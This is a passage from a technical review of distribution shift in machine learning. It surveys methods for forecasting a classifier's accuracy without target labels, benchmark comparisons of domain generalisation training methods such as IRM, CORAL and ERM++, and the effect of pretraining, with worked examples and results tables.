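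$$\Pr_{\text{source}}[s(x)<t]=\text{error}_S(f),\qquad \widehat{\text{error}}_T(f)=\Pr_{\text{target}}[s(x)<t].$$

For example, suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 held-out source examples wrong. The developer sets the threshold so that 100 of the 1,000 score below it, though these need not be the same 100 that the classifier got wrong. If 250 of 1,000 target examples score below this threshold, the forecast accuracy is 75%.

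Fitting the threshold to the classifier matters. In *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, Deng and Zheng (2020) tried a fixed threshold, forecasting accuracy as the share of examples with a confidence above 0.7. The forecasts had a typical error of 1.5 points on three sets of ordinary photos, but 18 points on two sets of digits.

The table gives the average error of three forecasts in percentage points, as Garg and colleagues measured it after temperature scaling. The last three rows use classes made up of several subtypes, such as a class "dog" made up of breeds:

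| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Microscope images of cells | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 17 classes of living things, same subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
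| 17 classes of living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| 26 classes of objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

Thresholding predicts accuracy better than average confidence does in every row, much better for most image shifts but only slightly better for the cells and the reviews. It is also the best of the three methods on new subtypes, but its average error there, 11 or 18 points, is too large for most decisions.

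### When the classifier stays confident

The classifier in the earlier example, which tells cows from camels by the background, is right for 90% of source photos and 20% of target photos. The target backgrounds are just as clear as the source ones, so the classifier is just as confident about them. If its confidence falls below the threshold for 100 of 1,000 source photos, it will do so for about 100 of 1,000 target photos too, and the forecast accuracy will be about 90% instead of the correct 20%. Using average confidence gives the same forecast.

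A classifier that also uses a stable feature becomes less confident when the spurious feature's correlation with the label reverses, but confidence may fall much less than accuracy. In the 85%/95% example, the best source classifier is 99% confident when its two features agree and 77% confident when they disagree. The features disagree far more often in the target where the spurious feature is right only 10% of the time, so average confidence falls from 95% to 82%. Thresholded confidence, with ties broken at random, forecasts 79% accuracy, while the true accuracy is 10%.

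Yet Garg and colleagues prove that their method gives the correct accuracy in a similar model, however much the spurious correlation changes. Their model differs in that the stable feature is never wrong, though its strength varies. A linear classifier adds the two features together, so the classifier makes a mistake only where the spurious feature points to the wrong class and the stable one is weak. Low scores also come only from examples where the two features disagree. If such examples become four times as common in the target, errors and low scores both quadruple, and the threshold stays correct.

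In the 85%/95% example, the stable feature is sometimes wrong, so the classifier's error rate on examples where the features disagree differs between domains. It is 23% in the source and 98% in the target. Even if the stable feature is always right, the method fails when the feature's strength changes. For example, the forecast is too high when the feature's strongest values disappear from the target.

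### How often pairs of networks agree

One way to estimate a classifier's error without labels is to train a second copy that differs only in its random seed and measure how often the two disagree. If they give different answers on 15% of inputs, the estimated error is 15%. This estimate is often nearly right on the source domain, but it doesn't count inputs where both copies make the same mistake, which often happens under shift.

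*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) plotted how often pairs of networks agree on OOD data against how often they agree on ID data, using the probit scale. Whenever OOD accuracy plotted against ID accuracy fell close to a line, agreement did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. Agreement can be measured without labels, so a developer can use the agreement line to estimate the accuracy line.

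Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 92% of source inputs and 78% of target inputs, and another pair agrees on 85% and 67%. The line through these two points has a slope of about 0.9 and an intercept of about −0.5. For a network with 90% ID accuracy, the forecast target accuracy is then 74%, using the calculation from the section on accuracy lines. In practice, one fits the line to many pairs. A refined version, ALine-D, also uses each network's agreement with the others on target inputs and solves for all the accuracies together. It needs at least three networks, which can be snapshots from a single training run. For such snapshots, the average error was 2.2 percentage points on one re-creation of CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

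Baek and colleagues compared ALine-D with simpler forecasts. Average errors are again in points:

| Target | ALine-D | Thresholded confidence | Average confidence | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, a re-created test set | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 9.0 |
| Microscope images of cells | 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.7 |
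| Tumour data | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.3 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife photos | 5.0 | 12.1 | 4.5 | 7.4 |

ALine-D's lead over thresholded confidence is small in the first three rows, and on ImageNet-V2 thresholded confidence had the lower error (1.1 against 2.1). The paper describes ALine-D as ahead even where accuracy does not fall on a line, but plain average confidence did best on the wildlife photos.

The method's main attraction is that a developer can check without labels whether there is reason to distrust its forecast, because widely scattered agreement points are a warning sign. For the tumour data, agreement scattered widely ($R^2$ of 0.23), and so did accuracy (0.26). For the satellite images, both values exceeded 0.99. The agreement and accuracy lines matched only for neural networks, and differed for random forests and nearest neighbours.

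This check can give false reassurance because it relies on a pattern that has been observed but not proved. Suppose that three networks all label animals by the background, and misread the background in 0%, 10% and 20% of photos. Backgrounds are as clear in the target as in the source, so each pair of networks agrees equally often in both, and agreement lies exactly on the diagonal. The forecasts therefore equal the ID accuracies of 90%, 82% and 74%. The true target accuracies are 20%, 26% and 32%, so the forecasts are far too high and rank the networks in reverse order.

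### A bound from a critic

Threshold and agreement methods estimate accuracy but don't show how wrong the estimate might be. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) show that earlier estimates are good on average but tend to overstate accuracy, and do so more as the classifier gets worse. They aim instead for an upper limit on the classifier's error.

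Their method trains a second classifier, the critic $h'$, to agree with the classifier $h$ as often as possible in the source and to disagree with it as often as possible in the target. The disagreement discrepancy is the rate of disagreement in the target minus the rate in the source:

$$\Delta(h,h')=\varepsilon_T(h,h')-\varepsilon_S(h,h').$$

If the critic were the true labelling rule $y^*$, these disagreement rates would be the error rates of $h$, so the target error is exactly $\varepsilon_S(h)+\Delta(h,y^*)$. Nobody knows $\Delta(h,y^*)$ without target labels. But the true rule was not chosen to make $h$ look bad, whereas the critic was. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true rule. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the samples, it follows that

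$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\hat\varepsilon_S(h)+\hat\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}},$$

where hats mark measured values and $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of source and target examples. At 95% confidence, the last term adds 2.7 points with 10,000 examples from each domain and 8.7 points with 1,000. The bound resembles the classical one of Ben-David and colleagues, but it fixes one of the two classifiers in advance and has no $\lambda$. The assumption about the critic takes the place of $\lambda$.

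The critic is a linear classifier on the network's own activations or outputs, so it can use only what the network has learned to represent. In the animal photo example, whether the bound holds therefore depends on whether the activations contain the animal's shape. If they do, a critic that uses shape disagrees with the background rule on 10% of source photos and 80% of target photos. The discrepancy is 70 points, and the bound on the error is 80%, which equals the true error. If the activations contain only the background, the critic has nothing that distinguishes the two domains, so the discrepancy is about zero and the bound is 10%, while the true error is still 80%. The earlier work on refitting last layers gives some reason to expect the first case, since networks trained on birds with misleading backgrounds had still learned usable features of the birds.

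Rosenfeld and Garg report that the bound held "effectively 100% of the time", even where accuracy fell by as much as 70 points, and that the few violations occurred with one type of learned representation. The tests covered several image benchmarks, including satellite images, corrupted photos and classes with new subtypes, but not the standard datasets in which a known spurious feature's correlation with the label reverses, which would have been a harder test. Because the bound is cautious, it can lie well above the true error, and as an estimate the method was on average only about as accurate as its rivals.

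### Measures of the model itself

Some proposals are based on a directly measurable property of good classifiers. Theoretical work on generalisation suggests that small weights are one such property. The size of a layer's weights can be measured by the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, or by the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input. Smaller norms limit how sharply the output can change as the input changes.

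*Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness* (Ng, Cho and colleagues, 2022) tested both norms on 3,222 image and text classifiers and more than 100 pairs of training and test domains. The correlation with OOD accuracy was close to zero or negative. The paper gives no individual figures, so some kinds of network may be exceptions. One reason to expect a poor result is that, in many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes the Frobenius norms but none of the predictions. Another is that a weight norm has the same value for every target domain, so it cannot show that a classifier will do well at one hospital and badly at another.

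Neighbourhood invariance depends on the target inputs. For each input, one makes ten altered copies, for example by changing the colours of a photo or replacing words in a sentence, and the classifier labels them. The input's score is the share of copies that get the most common label. If eight of ten copies of a photo get the label "cow" and two get "camel", the photo's score is 0.8. The measure is the average of these scores over all inputs.

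To compare rankings, Ng and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of classifiers the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The simple alterations below are flips and crops for images and random word replacement for text:

| Classifiers | Best alteration | Simple alteration | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
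| Reviews, small convolutional networks | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Reviews, RoBERTa (a pretrained language model) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Sentence pairs, small convolutional networks | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Sentence pairs, RoBERTa | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

For images, the measure can do better or much worse than thresholded confidence, depending on the alteration used. For RoBERTa on reviews, random word replacement works almost as well as the most elaborate alteration. But for RoBERTa on sentence pairs from clinical notes, random replacement had a tau of only 0.01, compared with 0.54 for the best alteration and 0.35 for thresholded confidence.

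Ng and colleagues also report that invariance forecasts accuracy with smaller errors, in percentage points, than thresholded confidence does, but the comparison is uneven. To turn invariance into a forecast, they fitted a line to other classifiers' accuracies on the same target, which requires target labels that thresholded confidence did not use. This problem does not affect the rankings above.

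### An independent comparison

Each of these methods did well in its own developers' tests. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on the same 1,444 trained classifiers and 29 target datasets, 27 of images and two of text. The ten include thresholded confidence, difference of confidences, agreement on the line and neighbourhood invariance. Two others, COT and COTT, use optimal transport, which measures how much the predicted labels in the target would have to change to match the label frequencies in the source. The remaining four are scores computed from a network's outputs or features. The benchmark leaves out methods that require further training and has no results for the disagreement discrepancy.

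For each dataset, the benchmark reports Spearman's rank correlation between a method's scores and the true accuracies of the classifiers. This tests whether a method can rank classifiers, not whether it can forecast how accurate one will be. Yu and colleagues count a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeds 0.7. The table shows five of the methods on a selection of datasets:

| Target | Thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement | COTT |
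|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| New backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| New image styles (OfficeHome) | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Satellite images | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Wildlife photos | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Tumour data | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Water birds on land | 0.22 | 0.83 | −0.19 | 0.47 | −0.88 |
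| Blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
| Ill women, chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

Nine of the ten methods were effective on CIFAR-10 with corruptions, the kind of shift that earlier work mostly relied on, but at most one was effective on the last three rows. The published correlations, averaged over all 29 datasets, are 0.68 for thresholded confidence, 0.67 for agreement, 0.59 for COTT and 0.26 for difference of confidences. Neighbourhood invariance averages 0.51 over the 27 image datasets. It beat thresholded confidence on re-created versions of CIFAR-10, which are much like those in its original tests, but not on satellite or microscope images.

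The simplest method in the benchmark is therefore far behind on average, yet it is the only effective one for water birds on land. The ten methods do not include plain average confidence or, more seriously, ID accuracy. If an accuracy line has a positive slope, forecasts read off it rank classifiers exactly as ID accuracy does. The refined version can do better, but the unlabelled target data may contribute nothing to the correlation of 0.996 for agreement on ImageNet-V2, because ID accuracy alone already ranks classifiers almost perfectly there.

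In the last three rows, the target is the group for which a known spurious feature is misleading. Most blond people in CelebA's training photos are women, and classifiers confidently label blond men as not blond. To check whether the groups' narrowness was the problem, Yu and colleagues split another image dataset by class, which also gives narrow groups but without a strong spurious feature. On these groups, five methods had average correlations of 0.64 to 0.79, which supports their explanation that spurious features cause the failures. They acknowledge that COTT also fails because it assumes that label frequencies change little, whereas each of the three groups in the table contains only one label. Those three groups have only 180 to 661 examples and 30 classifiers each, so individual values are uncertain.

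A method's forecasts can correlate highly with actual accuracy across all classifiers and still be a poor guide to choosing among the best ones. On one split of NICO++, thresholded confidence had a correlation of 0.95 overall but only 0.46 among the classifiers it ranked highest. A method that estimates accuracy with small errors may also rank classifiers poorly. On the tumour data, agreement gave the smallest errors, in percentage points, in the tests by Baek and colleagues, but its ranking was worse than random in ODP-Bench, which used other classifiers.

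### Newer methods

Methods from 2026 mostly refine the estimate under a stated assumption. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reweights the source data to match chosen statistics of the target inputs while changing the source distribution as little as possible. It reports estimates of target error that are 30% to 70% better than those of leading alternatives. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares average confidence with an optimal-transport estimate. The error of average confidence grew as the mix of predicted labels changed more, while most errors of the optimal-transport estimate stayed below 10 points. The optimal-transport estimate uses the label frequencies of the training data as its reference, so a real change in label frequencies could make it inaccurate. ODP-Bench is older than both methods, so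 its comparison includes neither.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that research on forecasting accuracy without labels has mostly relied on strong assumptions about the source of the change, commonly covariate shift. The paper itself considers changes in the population and faults in the data together. More unlabelled data cannot replace such assumptions, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) also points out.

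### Noticing that a forecast has failed

Each forecast depends on a different assumption, and some failures leave traces in unlabelled data:

| Forecast | What has to hold | Warning sign without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Confidence matches accuracy in the target | The mix of predicted labels changes |
| Thresholded confidence | The source threshold still separates off as many examples as there are errors | The target contains subtypes absent from the source |
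| Agreement on the line | The accuracy line matches the agreement line | Agreement scatters widely around its line |
| Disagreement discrepancy | The critic's discrepancy is at least that of the true labels | A score from the critic's training suggests that the bound is too tight |
| Neighbourhood invariance | The alterations resemble natural variation in the target | Different alterations rank the classifiers differently |

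These signs may all be absent when every network relies on the background and the backgrounds look the same in both domains. The user then needs knowledge of the task or some labels. Ten labels can be enough to reveal a large drop in accuracy. A classifier with 90% accuracy would get five or fewer of ten random examples right less than 0.2% of the time, while one with 20% accuracy would do so more than 99% of the time.

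A small labelled sample is also a strong alternative to label-free forecasts. Accuracy on 100 random target examples differs from the true accuracy by at most 4 percentage points on average, whatever the shift. Thresholded confidence had a smaller error on several of the milder shifts but a much larger one on new subtypes. If a hospital can have 100 records labelled, label-free forecasts are therefore most useful for deciding when to collect those labels or for monitoring the classifier between labelled samples.

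## Do training methods built for domain shift beat plain training?

A developer can try to train a classifier that will transfer, instead of forecasting whether one will. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for doing this, called domain generalisation methods. They train on labelled examples from several source domains and use no target data. Many minimise the same average loss as plain training, plus a term that depends on which domain each example came from.

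### What the methods add

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in 2019, splits a classifier into a network $\varphi$ that computes features and a final layer $w$ that turns them into a prediction. It looks for features for which a single final layer is optimal in every training domain:

$$\min_{\varphi,\,w}\;\sum_{d} R_d(w\circ\varphi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'} R_d(w'\circ\varphi)\ \text{ for every training domain } d,$$

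where $R_d$ is the average loss in domain $d$. Deep networks cannot easily enforce this constraint exactly, so implementations replace it with a penalty. For each domain, they take the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the final layer and multiply it by a strength $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0$, IRM is plain training.

Suppose that a stable feature agrees with the label in 85% of cases at two source hospitals of equal size, while a spurious feature agrees in 95% of cases at the first and 80% at the second. The best weight on the stable feature is 1.73 at both hospitals, but the best weight on the spurious feature is 2.94 at the first and 1.39 at the second. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) has to drop the spurious feature, because it requires a single final layer that is optimal at both hospitals, and no layer that uses this feature can be. Plain training on the pooled data gives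 the spurious feature a weight of 1.95, which is larger than 1.73, so the classifier follows it whenever the two features disagree. At a third hospital where the spurious feature agrees with the label in only 10% of cases, IRM would be right 85% of the time and plain training 10%.

Distributionally robust training, usually in the form called group DRO, minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. The groups may be domains, or combinations such as "water bird on land". *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example in which one rule has an error of 30% in every domain, while another has no error in half of the domains and 50% in the rest. Plain training picks the second rule because its average error is lower, at 25%, while group DRO picks the first because its worst error is lower. If the target is any mixture of the training groups, the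 loss on the target cannot exceed the loss on the worst group, but this guarantee does not extend to a wholly new domain.

Feature alignment trains the network to produce similar features in all source domains. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the features' means and covariances (how the features vary together). Adversarial removal of domain information, described earlier, has the same goal.

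### DomainBed

By 2020, many papers had reported gains over plain training, but they used different datasets, networks and tuning procedures. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced a common testbed, DomainBed, and used it to compare plain training with thirteen other algorithms on seven image benchmarks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain in turn, tried 20 random settings of each algorithm, and repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 networks.

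Two of the benchmarks consist of handwritten digits, coloured in one and rotated in the other. PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet mix photos with drawings and other styles. VLCS combines four photo collections, and TerraIncognita contains wildlife photos from four camera locations.

On four benchmarks with published results to compare, plain training averaged 81.9% accuracy, while the best published competitors on each benchmark averaged 81.6%. Plain training did this well partly because it used a larger network. Replacing ResNet-18, which some earlier work had used, with ResNet-50 raised its average over all seven benchmarks from 62.8% to 66.6%. Some published gains may therefore have come from comparing against a weak baseline.

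When all fourteen algorithms used the same networks and tuning budget, the differences were small. The researchers report that no algorithm beat plain training by more than one point on average. Their own table contains an exception, which appears only under one of three ways of choosing an algorithm's settings, such as its learning rate or $\lambda$:

- Training-domain validation chooses the setting with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the source domains. This is selection by ID accuracy.
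- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains without one source domain, tests on it, and repeats this for every source. It chooses the setting with the highest average accuracy.
- Oracle selection uses labelled examples from the target domain.

The average accuracies over the seven benchmarks, in percent, were:

| Algorithm | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
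| Plain training | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| Mixup (blends examples from different domains) | 66.7 | 63.8 | 69.0 |
| DANN (adversarial alignment) | 66.1 | 63.4 | 67.7 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| Group DRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |

CORAL beats plain training by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation. TerraIncognita and the coloured digits account for 1.1 of those points, and CORAL's results on both varied considerably between repetitions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that no improvement in their study was statistically significant, but with only three repetitions, the study could easily have missed a real gain of one point.

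Ties with plain training were also likely because most of the algorithms can be set to behave like it. Some still did much worse. On DomainNet, the largest benchmark, IRM and group DRO were about seven points behind plain training, which accounts for most of IRM's overall deficit and more than half of group DRO's.

Around the same time, Koh and colleagues also found that existing training methods did not close the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on WILDS, which contains data from hospitals, satellites and other real sources.

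### How the choice of settings changes the result

Plain training's average varies by 5.5 points between the three selection criteria, which is three times CORAL's largest lead. If a researcher tunes CORAL on the target domain but tunes plain training on the source domains, CORAL appears to win by 2.6 points. Plain training would gain 2.1 of those points if it were also tuned on the target domain.

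Oracle selection remains contested. *Moment Alignment* (2025) defends it as the more realistic option, because few practitioners would deploy a model without checking it on at least some target data. That describes practice reasonably well, but those practitioners could also train on the target labels, so a fair comparison would have to give plain training that option. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that its method ranked first or second on the real DomainBed datasets, but this was under oracle selection, and the method had no significant advantage on the synthetic digits.

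Leave-one-domain-out validation resembles deployment more closely than pooled validation does, yet it gave lower accuracy for every algorithm in the table. Zaveri (2026) tested whether a more careful version does better in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*. The rule takes the 16 settings out of 64 with the best pooled validation accuracy. It then picks the one with the highest average leave-one-domain-out accuracy minus the standard deviation across source domains, which favours settings whose accuracy varies less between domains.

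Zaveri developed this rule on two datasets and froze it before testing it on 14 target domains from two others, TerraIncognita and SVIRO, a set of car-interior images. It beat pooled validation by 0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to +0.96, doing better on five targets and worse on nine. It gained 2.7 points at one camera location and lost 4.3 in one car model. Choosing settings by their steadiness across known domains did not reliably find better ones for a new domain, though the interval is too wide to establish that the two criteria are equally good.

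### Tuning the baseline further

DomainBed tuned only a few parts of plain training. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, also tuned the length of training and the starting weights, and retrained on the validation examples after choosing the settings. They averaged the network's weights over the course of training, which tends to produce a solution less sensitive to small changes in the weights, and trained the new final layer briefly before adjusting the rest of the network. None of these changes penalises differences between domains.

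The averages below are for the five DomainBed datasets other than digits, all with ResNet-50. SWAD is another way of averaging weights, and MIRO is a penalty that keeps the features close to those of the pretrained network:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain training | 64.2% |
| CORAL | 64.5% |
| Plain training with SWAD | 66.9% |
| CORAL with SWAD | 67.3% |
| MIRO with SWAD | 68.1% |
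| ERM++ with the standard starting weights | 67.6% |
| ERM++ | 68.9% |
| ERM++ with MIRO | 69.4% |

Averaging weights with SWAD adds 2.7 points to plain training, while CORAL adds 0.3 without SWAD and 0.4 with it. ERM++ beats all the earlier methods in the table, but only with its better starting weights. With the standard starting weights, it scores half a point below MIRO with SWAD. Removing weight averaging from ERM++ lowers its score by 3.0 points, more than removing any other component does.

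Even the same baseline scores differently depending on who runs it. In DomainBed's results, plain training averages 63.3% on these five datasets, not 64.2%, and CORAL would have led that lower score by more than a point. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports a larger discrepancy on TerraIncognita. The usually quoted figure for plain training is 46.1%, and the published figure for IB-ERM, a method that limits how much information the features carry, is 56.4%. In the paper's own runs, the two methods scored 49.0% and 50.3%, which reduced IB-ERM's lead from 10.3 points to 1.3. On OfficeHome, IB-ERM scored 1.5 points below plain training.

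### The influence of pretraining

Most of these classifiers start from a network that someone has already trained on a larger collection of images. The choice of that network can affect OOD accuracy far more than the choice between plain training and CORAL. Teterwak and colleagues compared several starting points, all with their improved form of plain training:

| Network and starting weights | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average on the five datasets |
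|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard weights | 76.1% | 66.6% |
| ResNet-50, AugMix (trained to tolerate altered images) | 79.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50, A1 (heavily tuned for ImageNet) | 80.4% | 62.3% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 79.2% | 65.3% |
| ViT-B, CLIP (400 million captioned web images) | 80.2% | 76.9% |
| ViT-B, DINOv2 (142 million curated images) | 84.5% | 78.6% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggested that, among networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet mainly determines how well a network transfers. The A1 weights are a counterexample because they score 4.3 points higher than the standard weights on ImageNet but 4.3 points lower on the new domains.

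Careless training can also make a good starting model worse. CLIP can classify images from class names alone, and it averages about 68% on the five datasets without any training on them. An earlier plain-training baseline with a ViT-B network reached only 61.1%. MIRO, which adds a penalty to discourage the network from forgetting what it has learned, reached 73.7%. This specialised method clearly beat the ordinary baseline, although ERM++ scored higher still without MIRO's penalty.

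A strong pretrained network may already have been trained on images very like those in the target domain. Teterwak and colleagues used LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, as a stand-in for pretraining data and searched it for copies of test images. They found near-duplicates for 8% of the sampled OfficeHome images, 9% for PACS and 7.5% for DomainNet, but none for TerraIncognita or two WILDS datasets. CLIP without further training was 96.1% accurate on PACS but only 55.3% accurate on the WILDS tumour data, where chance is 50%. Pretraining still helped on such unfamiliar images. With ERM++, DINOv2 weights raised accuracy on the tumour data from 89.4% to 95.9%.

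Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured this dependence by comparing a network trained in full with one whose last layer alone was trainable. The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with its labels:

| Target | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, photos | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |
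| OfficeHome, average | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| VLCS, average | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| TerraIncognita, average | 37.6% | 48.1% |

The pretrained features were already good enough for photos, and training the network further helped little or even hurt. The source data made a large difference for sketches, which look unlike ImageNet. On OfficeHome, skipping further training of the network gained 2.4 points, about as much as CORAL had gained in DomainBed.

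The researchers therefore recommend comparing methods on networks trained from scratch or pretrained without labels, so that the result depends more on the source domains. They also recommend testing each trained model on several target domains, which makes it harder to tune a method to just one of them.

Under this protocol, the rankings of ten methods changed. Fishr, which aligns gradients across domains, fell from third place to eighth with a ResNet-50. RSC, which hides the features a network relies on most during training, rose from seventh to second. SWAD came first with every type of pretraining and without any. It beat plain training by 3.3 points with the ResNet-50 and by 2.0 with a vision transformer. CORAL beat plain training by 2.1 points with the ResNet-50 but by only 0.1 with the transformer. Yu and colleagues agree that, in practice, one should start from the strongest pretrained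 weights available.

### Why specialised objectives gain so little

If pretrained features already suffice, no training method has much left to improve. This is nearly true of PACS today. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier on features from a large CLIP model averaged 98.59% with plain training on the pooled source domains. A method that also used domain information had the same average. That method beat plain training in most configurations with other models, but with a medium-sized CLIP model it gained only 0.09 points.

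Pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because specialised objectives also fail to beat plain training when networks are not pretrained. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) trained networks from random weights to recognise activities from a phone's motion sensors. When the target was a different dataset, no alternative objective significantly beat plain training, and several were significantly worse. ERM++ came closest, with an average gain of 0.8 points that was not significant. Its gain varied somewhat with architecture, and was 2.0 and 2.3 points with two of the networks.

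Another explanation is that relying on spurious features does not lower a classifier's score on most benchmarks, according to the work on misspecified benchmarks. In the first version of their paper (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that the coloured digits are the only DomainBed dataset where the domain affects the relation between image and label. In the others, the domain probably changes only what the images look like. A method that removes spurious features then prevents little harm and may discard useful information.

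Even when the shift is harmful, these methods do not always beat plain training. On the coloured digits, with settings chosen by validation on the training domains, plain training averaged 51.5% accuracy, and twelve of the thirteen other methods were within 0.6 points of it. Colour agrees with the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of cases in the three domains, while the shape of the digit can predict the label in at most 75%. When the 10% domain is the target, a classifier that uses colour scores higher on both training domains, so validation on them favours settings that let it use colour.

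More fundamentally, a few training domains cannot reveal which relations are invariant. Suppose one spurious feature agrees with the label in 95% of cases at the first hospital and 80% at the second, while another agrees in 80% at the first and 95% at the second. A network can add the two together. If their errors are independent within each label, both are right in 76% of cases and both are wrong in 1%, at either hospital. The sum therefore passes IRM's test. A classifier that follows it, guessing when the features disagree, is right 87.5% of the time at these two hospitals. At a third hospital, where each feature agrees with the label in 10% of cases, the same classifier is right 10% of the time.

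In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) proved that IRM can fail in a linear model unless there are more training domains than dimensions of spurious variation. They also showed that it can fail badly for nonlinear classifiers when the target domain differs enough from the training domains. DomainBed's datasets each have two to five source domains, but photos can differ in far more ways than that.

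Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, add that a method can damage useful features. A classifier needs to retain all the information about the stable causes of the label, even when part of it is enough to fit the training domains. For example, a network might recognise every cow in the training photos by its horns, then fail on a farm with hornless cows. Alignment may discard other stable features, such as body shape, to make the domains look alike. Averaging several networks, or one network's weights over the course of training, makes it more likely that some of these features survive. This is consistent with SWAD's repeated success, but so are other explanations of weight averaging. Vuong and colleagues report that their own alignment method, designed to preserve such information, did best in all their tests.

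### Where specialised methods do help

IRM can outperform plain training when a correlation is known to reverse between source and target, if its settings are chosen by a criterion other than source accuracy. With oracle selection, which uses target labels to choose settings, IRM averaged 67.7% on DomainBed's coloured digits, against 57.8% for plain training. Both methods had the same access to target labels, so the advantage is real, but a developer without those labels could not have obtained it this way.

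CORAL's most repeatable gain over plain training is on OfficeHome. The gain was 2.0 to 2.8 points under all three of DomainBed's selection criteria, and 5.3 points when Yu and colleagues tested CORAL with a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels. SWAD, which doesn't align domains, had the same gain in that ResNet-50 test, and CORAL's advantage disappeared with the vision transformer.

Group DRO is most useful when the harmful groups are known and the target contains the same groups in different proportions. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) reported gains of 10 to 40 points in worst-group accuracy on two image tasks and one text task. They also found that group DRO needs stronger regularisation than usual, such as stopping training early. Without it, a large network can fit every training example, and group DRO has little left to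 improve because the loss is near zero in all groups.

Knowing the groups also allows simpler remedies, such as refitting the last layer on balanced groups, which worked well for the bird photos. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022) also found that balancing the training data can work about as well as specialised methods. Yu and colleagues point out that choosing settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy can greatly reduce performance on the worst group. A method described as working without group labels therefore has an unfair advantage if its developers used those labels to choose its settings.

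## Do causally selected features transfer better than all the features?

A developer can choose features before training instead of relying on a training method to find the stable ones. This is practical for tables, such as patient records or census answers, because each column has a known meaning, so the developer can consider whether it records a cause of the label, an effect of it, or neither. Many researchers expect causes to transfer best. For example, smoking damages patients' lungs in every hospital, but how often doctors order a particular scan for lung patients depends on local habits.

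### Why causes should transfer

Suppose that a fixed mechanism produces an outcome $Y$ from its direct causes $Z$:

$$Y = f(Z)+\varepsilon ,$$

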